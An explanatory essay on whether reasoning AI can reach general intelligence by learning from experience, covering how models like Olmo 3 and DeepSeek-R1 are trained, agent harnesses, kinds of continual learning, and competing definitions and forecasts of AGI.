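# Whether reasoning AI can reach general intelligence by learning from experience, and what researchers mean by AGI

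## Reasoning models, agents and the ways a machine can learn from experience

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, though researchers disagree about what qualifies. In 2026 their argument centres on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. With the right software around it, a reasoning model can also act as an agent, which pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and acting again.

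Most of these agents do not get better at a job by doing it. An employee who spends six months in an accounts department learns things that no manual contains, but a language model used there for six months usually ends with the same weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) as it started with. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, have argued that agents will have to learn mostly from their own experience. Other researchers think the gap is smaller than it looks, or that it matters less. The debate is confusing partly because people use "experience" for several different processes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how developers build these systems.

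### From human text to a reasoning model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Most companies keep their training recipes private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of how the Allen Institute for AI made a family of open models.

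The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights. It was pretrained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), largely text from the web, along with academic papers. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct token a little more probable. Over trillions of repetitions, the weights come to encode a good deal of grammar, fact and method, nearly all of it second-hand. The team then trained the model on 100 billion more tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another 100 billion to prepare it for long documents. That last step extended its context, the text and other input a model can take into account at one time, to about 65,000 tokens.

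At this point the model is a base model, good at continuing text. It has already trained on some reasoning, because the team deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning into the middle stage. This makes it harder to tell what the later stages add.

The Olmo team next uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, many of them machine-generated. In preference tuning, the model then trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and training adjusts its weights to favor the better one. After that, the team uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a passing software test. The model attempts each problem without being shown how to solve it, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

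The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described this process in an unusually bare form. Its researchers took a base model, skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 separate attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer, and an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

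advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and format is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it in the others. A cap limits how far one step can move the model, and a penalty applies if it drifts too far from a reference copy. If all 16 attempts succeed, they all match the average, so the model learns nothing from them. For this reason, the Olmo developers discarded questions that the model already answered too reliably, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy their work consumed.

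DeepSeek's researchers ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and in them it checked its work or tried another approach, although it was not directly rewarded for doing either. The answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so the company brought back examples of readable, human-style reasoning to train the model it named R1.

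Experience here means data that an agent produces by interacting with an environment, rather than data that people made. These attempts qualify, although the environment is only a question and a marking program. They also take up a modest part of the process. The Olmo team spent roughly 56 days on its 32-billion-weight reasoning model, about 47 of them on the base model and 9 on everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning. Other developers may divide the time very differently.

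### From a reasoning model to an agent

A reasoning model by itself only produces text. To do something like send an invoice, it needs a harness, the software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. When asked to bill a customer, the model writes a request to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the model's context. The model then drafts the invoice, and the harness submits it to the accounting system. If the system returns an error message, the harness adds it to the context so the model can try again.

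People use the word "harness" loosely, sometimes for a whole product and sometimes for the program that runs a benchmark. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions that a system must meet while the task is running: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools for perceiving and altering something outside the model; active management of what enters and leaves the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. A system without the loop would answer once and stop. If it had no such control, nobody could tell whether it did what it reported. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a narrower definition, in which the harness is a device for giving the model the context it needs at each step and nothing else. Under both definitions, the harness does not change the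 model's weights.

The harness can still change what the agent achieves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as its context filled. Engineers added a routine that cleared the context. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so the routine became useless. An agent's success therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The same difficulty arises with ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games.

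### Four processes that go by one name

Suppose a wholesaler never puts freight on a customer's invoice and instead bills the total separately at the end of the quarter. Most businesses don't do this, so a newly installed AI assistant lists freight beside the goods, and a clerk has to correct it. The rule could end up in any of four places.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How long it lasts | Who benefits |
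|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning before release | The weights | Until the developer replaces the model | Every copy |
| Adaptation within the context | Only the text in front of the model | Until the session ends or the text drops out | One conversation |
| Notes or files kept between sessions | Stored text, which the harness puts back into the context | Until someone edits or deletes it | One user, or everyone who shares the store |
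| Changes to the weights during use | The weights, or a small add-on to them | Until later training overwrites it | One user, one company or every copy, depending on whose weights change |

Reinforcement learning before release is a poor way to teach the freight rule. The developer would have to know about the rule, build practice invoices and write a checker that fails any invoice with a freight line. Every copy of the model would then leave freight off, which is wrong for almost every other customer. A sensible developer would instead train the model on hundreds of invented companies with different odd rules, so that it learns to look for a billing policy before it bills anyone. This would help the wholesaler, but the model would still have to get the wholesaler's own rule some other way.

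The quickest way to teach the model the rule is for the clerk to type it. The model can then apply the rule without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. A single correction can be enough to get the next invoice right, but the rule is lost when a new session begins the next morning. It may be lost sooner, because harnesses commonly replace a long conversation with a summary when the context fills up, and the summary may omit the rule. Anthropic's engineers point out that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need.

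So the assistant, or the clerk, writes the rule in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) examines agents that revise written skills in this way while the model stays frozen. Besides storing a lesson, the agent must decide which tasks should use it. A repair rule learned from one family of programming problems can end up in the instructions for another family where it does not belong. The freight note could cause the same problem if the wholesaler bought a firm that bills in the ordinary way. An advantage of notes is that a person can read and fix them.

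Changing the weights during use is the rarest of the four ways to learn in ordinary products. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* that the major platforms never update weights for individual users. They tested what such updates might gain. Each night their system reviewed the day's conversations and trained a small add-on to the model. On 1,146 questions about ten software projects, it retained 80.4% of the relevant knowledge. A model that relied on summaries condensed three times retained 36.8%. The figure was 90.1% with the full conversations in context and 11.8% with nothing in context. This is good evidence against repeated summarising, but weaker evidence against a well-kept file, which need not be condensed three times. For the wholesaler, a nightly update like this could put the freight rule into an add-on that no other company uses.

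The coding company Cursor instead updates one model shared by all its users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it to everyone, as often as every five hours. Such a system would probably lose the freight rule, because thousands of other users want freight on the invoice, although Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

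In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared adapting a model through its context with adapting its weights. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a stream of 109 tasks across four settings, including a code repository and a database, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Without adaptation it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying records of earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights raised it slightly further, to 51.6%. With old attempts in its context, the agent often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and the weight updates partly restored those habits. Mirtaheri and colleagues call the replay method in-context learning, but in the terms of the table it is closer to kept files, because the records outlast each task.

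### Continual learning and world models

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience during use, without losing important earlier abilities. Whether a system does this at all is nearly a yes-or-no question, because it depends on whether anything persists from the system's work after release. How well it learns varies with how often it updates, how much it gets from each experience and how little it forgets. By this standard, the assistant with a freight note is already a continual learner, though a weak one if it needs a clerk to spot every mistake.

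The boundaries of continual learning are less settled than its core. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish in-context, storage-based and parameter-based continual learning, so they count adaptation that disappears when the session ends. If improvement has to last, such adaptation qualifies only while the context survives, though this distinction would matter much less if one session ran for months. They exclude new versions released by a provider because these are not continuous and autonomous adaptation, a rule that makes Cursor's releases every five hours hard to classify.

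The clause about earlier abilities addresses catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task disturbs the weights that supported an old one. A month of nightly training on the wholesaler's invoices might leave the assistant worse at sales tax. For decades this was the field's main problem, and researchers tried to solve it within the weights. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, report that the work has since spread to memory, skill libraries and other parts of the harness. The learner is then the whole system, so the answer to whether "the model" learns may differ from the answer for the agent.

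A world model is an internal representation that lets an agent predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. An assistant could know the freight rule without one. With a world model of the wholesaler's accounts, it could work out, before anyone had made the mistake, that a freight line on today's invoice means the customer pays twice when the quarterly bill arrives. The definition allows the representation to form from text, video or the agent's own trials, and does not require it to be a separate, identifiable component.

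### Two questions

Hou and colleagues think AGI requires learning from experience after release, because a general intelligence has to cope with a world that keeps changing and stronger static models will not be enough. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as important and as a weak point of current systems, but expresses doubt that any particular goal obviously depends on it. For example, a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model may still find something new there.

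Researchers who say AGI requires learning from experience could mean any of the four kinds. Reasoning models already learn through reinforcement learning before release. Learning through notes would require better versions of an existing product feature, whereas changing a model's weights on the job, safely and for each user, goes well beyond what the major platforms offer. Two people can therefore agree that AGI requires experience but disagree about nearly everything that follows, especially if they define AGI differently.

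## Definitions of AGI by what a system can do

Many definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability. A model that learned bookkeeping before release would be rated the same as one that learned it on the job if they did the work equally well. Experience can still matter, because some work may be impossible to do well without it and because several of the tests include learning among their tasks. Whether a system needs experience to qualify often depends on a detail of the definition, such as whether the system has to outperform a new employee or one with years in the job.

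### Economically valuable work

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People can apply this definition without a theory of intelligence, because employers already judge and price work. But "most", "outperform" and "autonomous" are each ambiguous.

Suppose an economy has 60 builders and carers who earn $30,000 each and 40 office workers who earn $90,000 each. A system that beats every office worker but cannot do physical work outperforms people in 40% of the jobs, which account for two-thirds of the pay. It is AGI only if "most" refers to pay rather than jobs. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, which an agent passes if it does a job and gets hired without revealing that it is an AI. Mann would declare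 "transformative AI", a term he prefers to AGI, once agents can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Which work is economically valuable can change, however. If machines did all the bookkeeping, bookkeeping would become cheap, people would earn their living from other work, and that work would then make up most of what is economically valuable. Developers could keep automating jobs for decades without meeting the definition. Fixing the list of jobs as of a particular year would solve this problem, but the charter contains no such list.

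Whether a system "outperforms" humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Fletcher and Khan point out that definitions of this sort could refer to the best person at a task, a random person or an average one. The person's time in the job also matters. In her first week, the wholesaler's new bookkeeper does not know that freight stays off the invoice, and a model that is good at bookkeeping in general might well outperform her. Six months later she knows that rule and dozens like it. The charter does not require learning on the job if the system only has to outperform the newcomer, but it probably does if the system has to outperform her after six months, at least in jobs with many unwritten rules.

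"Highly autonomous" presumably excludes an assistant whose invoices are correct only because a clerk checks each one. It is less clear whether it excludes an assistant that needs the clerk's help for ten minutes a week.

A harder case for the charter is a bundle of a thousand specialist models, each trained for one occupation. The bundle might outperform people at most valuable work and so count as AGI, but it couldn't do a new occupation until its developer trained another model. Many people would hesitate to call that general. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the wording "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which fits this intuition better but is even harder to test.

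### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a lot of money depended on how AGI was defined. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which would lose its commercial rights once AGI arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract like this needs a more concrete definition than the one in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024 *The Information* reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies, AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

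Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it doesn't measure intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject the profit test because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. The test would also wrongly exclude a brilliant system that its owner gave away.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Less now depended on the panel's verdict, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first. Its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end when the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came sooner. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold rewards delay and vagueness about what models can do.

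The clause no longer appears to be in effect. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that its license would become non-exclusive and that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a cap. The announcement did not mention AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference. Willison and *The Verge* both drew it, and it is the natural reading because none of the announced terms depends on AGI any longer. A day earlier, OpenAI's chief executive had published a new statement of the company's principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the statement is less concerned with a future AGI than the charter was.

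### Levels of performance and generality

In *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a grid for classifying AI systems, to avoid defining AGI by a single threshold. They modelled it on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. One axis is performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, which they define as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold" (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, 2025).

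An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 were only Emerging, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

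Morris and colleagues base their scheme on six principles. They judge a system by its capabilities, regardless of the mechanism that produces them, and require both generality and performance. They count cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones, so AGI does not need a robot body. A system qualifies if it can do the work, even if nobody deploys it. The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life, and AGI is a path with stages. The metacognitive tasks matter most to the question of learning from experience, because they include learning new skills. A developer may therefore give a system its initial abilities by any method, but the system must be able to learn new ones.

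The strictness of this requirement depends on the word "most", which is a problem here as it is in the charter. A Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile on most tasks. Read literally, the rule would count a system as an Expert AGI if it performed at the 95th percentile on 60% of tasks and worse than an unskilled person on the other 40%, including learning a new skill. Requiring the threshold on every task would put this system at the bottom of the scale, along with nearly every system that anyone is likely to build. Fletcher and Khan similarly object that the framework does not settle which tasks count or how to sample them.

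Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that critics have also objected to the framework's treatment of generality as binary. The criticism applies more to the grid than to the definition, because a range of tasks can be wider or narrower, but the grid has only two columns. A program that handles only invoices, payroll, tax and cash-flow forecasts therefore has to be classed as either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* instead offers a scale with several levels of generality.

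DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), describes the original framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. It adds a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, and a procedure for testing systems on them. Another group had already produced such a list, with scores.

### Testing a machine like a person

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Their test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory over decades by giving many different tests to large numbers of people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group indicates a broad ability, such as reasoning or visual processing. The theory places dozens of narrower abilities below these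 and a general factor above them.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten domains worth ten points each. A total of 100% signifies AGI.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
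| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
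| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The table shows rapid progress in mathematics and reasoning but none in storing new memories. The storage tests use everyday tasks, such as summarising the ending of a draft novel the system saw the day before, or formatting a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Another test is whether the system applies a user's corrections consistently and without prompting in later sessions, which is what the freight rule requires.

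An assistant with good notes might pass some of these tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of such help. They call long contexts and external search "capability contortions", strengths that developers use to cover for a weakness elsewhere. This makes their definition depend partly on how a system gets its results. If two assistants always follow the wholesaler's rule of leaving freight off invoices, a strict performance test should score them the same, even if one of them looked the rule up.

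Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website in August 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Their method lets other people produce new ones. It specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and graders may use the best tests available and publish their own estimates, so two graders may disagree.

One advantage of this definition over the charter's is that psychologists developed its underlying theory long before anyone wanted to declare AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which judges rival definitions against common criteria, rates this one highly because a developer cannot pick a favourable subset of domains after seeing the results. But it cautions that the definition's authors had to choose the weights and how to adapt the tests for machines, and that a system that covers the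 ten domains may still not cope with unfamiliar conditions.

A deeper problem with borrowing a theory of human differences is that human abilities depend on one another in ways a machine's may not. Someone who knows a lot of history must have been able to store it, so a test of knowledge is also indirect evidence of memory. GPT-5 scores nine out of ten for knowledge and zero for storage because its knowledge came from pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly test each ability separately, but their ten domains may still divide a machine's abilities in the wrong places, or miss one that psychologists never needed to test because everyone they studied had it.

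The LessWrong post *A bad definition of AGI* argues that language models lack something most people have. It compares their odd behaviour to a hairdresser who cuts a client's hair exactly as requested and then remarks that it looks awful. The post concedes that nobody can yet define the missing quality, which makes the argument hard to test, though not necessarily wrong.

### Whether a high total can hide a missing ability

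Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed earns nine points towards AGI, and Reynolds asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that a system could total 90% with perfect scores in nine domains and no long-term memory storage, although it would suffer from what they call "amnesia". They therefore recommend publishing the score in each domain alongside the total.

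The amnesiac system is still not AGI under their definition, because the threshold is 100%, which requires a full score in every domain regardless of the weights. The weights affect only how close a system appears to be to AGI, and at present that effect is small. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with an established list of 16 broad human abilities, six of which Hendrycks and colleagues excluded as physical or sensory. That list counts storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Merging those two domains and weighting the resulting nine equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%.

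The method of averaging makes a bigger difference. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets strong skills mask a missing one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is much less forgiving. With nine perfect domains and 1% for memory storage, the two methods give:

plain average = (9 × 100% + 1%) ÷ 10 = 90.1%

geometric mean = (1⁹ × 0.01)^(1/10) ≈ 63%

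If storage falls from 1% to zero, the geometric mean also falls to zero. That score would be fair if memory were indispensable, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get it, so it would not show what changed between them.

Human cases suggest that neither formula is right for every domain. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later. He could reason well for a few minutes at a time but could not have learned a new profession. He would meet a definition of general intelligence based on thinking through a problem, but not one based on managing a working life.

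The 100% threshold has its own drawback, because many well-educated adults would not meet it. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents someone who has mastered every tested dimension, not a typical graduate. Lowering the threshold to allow for this makes the weights matter again. At 95%, a system must earn at least half the points for memory storage, but it can pass without any adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. The test for adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player hears only "right" or "wrong" after each move. It is the closest thing in the battery to learning by trial and error, but it is worth one point out of 100, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

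### Generality without a human bar

All these definitions compare machines with people, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that this comparison has no fixed reference point because people differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools. Even a representative person would not be general in any formal sense, because human skills are adapted to a fairly narrow range of tasks.

If a system does not have to match humans to count as AGI, then AGI may already be several years old. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two researchers with long careers at Google, argued this in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They proposed a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes-or-no test. Earlier AI systems did one thing, such as playing chess or recognising speech. The language models of 2023 could discuss almost any topic and attempt many kinds of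 tasks, in many languages and increasingly with images and sound. They could also follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained to do, sometimes after seeing only a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though any modern phone is vastly better.

On this account, a model already shows general intelligence when it gets the next invoice right after the clerk types the freight rule. Learning within the context is enough, and the model doesn't need to retain the rule until the next morning. AGI would then not require experience after release, though more experience might produce a better AGI, much as later engineers produced better computers.

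The comparison with ENIAC is persuasive about kind but not about degree. A computer was clearly general-purpose if programmers could set it up to carry out any calculation, given enough time and storage. Language models have no equivalent property, only wide and patchy competence, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. The scorecard has no pass mark, even though the essay's title implies that models have passed. The psychologist Gary Marcus would set the mark much higher. In a 2022 definition that *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes, he asks for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The best-known chatbot when the essay appeared ran on GPT-4, which totals 27% in the table above, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could accept every number in that column without changing their minds.

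Others have also argued that some existing models are already AGI, sometimes on weaker grounds. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some frontier models are already a kind of AGI, citing Claude's ability to code about as well as the company's top engineers. That is evidence of strong performance in one field, but the scorecard argument is about breadth. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk claimed that GPT-4 was a form of AGI, a label that had legal consequences in that case.

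### How the definition changes the forecast

Predictions of when AGI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

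The 69-year gap is odd, because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, and a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how people picture the two targets rather than from a real difference in difficulty. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a year that included the release of ChatGPT, the date for "every task" moved by only 13 years.

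The targets are easy to mix up. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text under human review, describe the 2047 target as "every task" in their summary. In a later chapter, they describe it using an older survey's wording for a much easier target, carrying out most human professions as well as a typical person.

Forecasts for other targets are considerably earlier. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, gave a personal estimate in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) of a 50% chance that a company releases a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to the article, he reported that newer models had increased his confidence. Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, has a question on "weakly general AI", for which *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) gives a date of February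 2028.

| Target | Midpoint | Whose forecast |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus | February 2028 | Metaculus users, early 2026 |
| More than 95% on the Hendrycks test | End of 2028 | Khoja, October 2025 |
| AGI by Metaculus's criteria | About 2033 | Metaculus users, early 2026 |
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | AI researchers, 2023 |
| Full automation of labor | 2116 | AI researchers, 2023 |

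The definitions explain only some of the differences in the table. The forecasts also come from different people, and the researchers answered before reasoning models existed. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Sarma and colleagues also find that experts who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

In their forecast, Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, including its hallucinations and poor visual reasoning. But they think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, and they call it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. So even when AGI is defined by what a system can do, its arrival date depends largely on when systems can learn from experience.

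## Definitions of AGI by how a system learns, and the case for dropping the term

Some researchers go further and define intelligence by the ability to learn. Most of them would be less impressed by an assistant that already knows how to keep books than by one that has never seen an invoice but works out the wholesaler's freight rule after one correction. They disagree about how to measure this ability, and some think "AGI" is the wrong name for what they want to build.

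### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical of these definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), they surveyed about 70 informal definitions before settling on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that phrase into a formula.

In each round of their setup, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's situation is, and the agent responds with an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round, and the agent keeps them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent eventually detects this and changes its guess.

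Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every μ in E

The agent is π, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. Each μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves with every extra bit.

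Because E is infinite, its environments cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but continues with 58. An environment that rewards the answer 58 needs a longer program than one that rewards 10, so it gets less weight, and an agent scores higher by predicting the simpler pattern.

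The weights fall steeply. In an example with two environments, of complexity 3 and 10, a specialist earns the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one, while an all-rounder earns 0.9 in both.

specialist: (2⁻³ × 1) + (2⁻¹⁰ × 0) = 0.125

all-rounder: (2⁻³ × 0.9) + (2⁻¹⁰ × 0.9) ≈ 0.113

The specialist wins, which is an odd result for a measure of generality. The simple environment counts 128 times as much as the complex one, so even with a perfect score in the complex one, the all-rounder would need more than 99.2% in the simple one to beat the specialist. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) reports a recurrent criticism that the weights favor the simplest problems and are no substitute for an actual measure of difficulty. Having more complex environments could offset their lower weights, but only up to a point, because the weights of all environments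 add up to at most 1. If there were 128 environments of complexity 10, they would together count as much as the simple one, and an agent that handled them all would easily overtake the specialist. Beyond some level of complexity, however, all the remaining environments together count for almost nothing.

K also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the reference machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial". In a language with a built-in command for the second environment, the two complexities might be 12 and 2 instead of 3 and 10. The specialist would then score about 0.0002 and the all-rounder about 0.225.

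Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. The formula works better as a definition of intelligence than as a test for it.

Legg and Hutter's definition makes quite a strong claim about learning. Suppose two environments look identical at first, but the left button gives a reward in one and the right button gives it in the other. However much an agent already knows, it can do well in both only by pressing a button and seeing what happens. Legg and Hutter contrast Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

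They also show that exploration is hard to value because its worth depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the explorer has earned 36 and the other agent about 90, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead, with 936 to the other's 900 or so.

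The definition does not depend on how an agent learns. Formally, an agent is anything that chooses its next action based on the history so far. A language model with fixed weights qualifies, and it can score well by adapting within its context, at least until the early part of the history no longer fits in that context.

### The efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks it is a mistake to measure skill alone, however wide the range of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can buy skill at almost any given task by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. The skill then reflects the developers' effort as much as the system's intelligence. He proposed measuring "skill-acquisition efficiency" instead, which in rough form is:

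intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two assistants become equally good at the wholesaler's billing, and the step from what they had practised to what they now face is equally hard. Both needed 10 units of practice, but one began with 10 units of relevant knowledge and the other with 90. On this measure the first is five times as intelligent (1/20 against 1/100). Legg and Hutter's formula would give them the same score if they earned the same rewards.

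Chollet's approach explains the common intuition that someone who works out a proof shows more intelligence than someone who memorised it. But nobody knows how to measure a system's relevant experience. The trillions of words a model is trained on may include something close to any given task, and its developer may not know. The ARC tests avoid this problem by using abstract puzzles that should be unfamiliar to everyone and rely only on very basic knowledge, such as what an object is.

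In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This turns Chollet's sliding scale into a threshold set at human learning ability. Like OpenAI's charter, the definition doesn't specify which human. If "any skill a human can" covers every skill that someone can learn, no individual human would pass, because no single person could become a concert violinist, a surgeon and a chess grandmaster.

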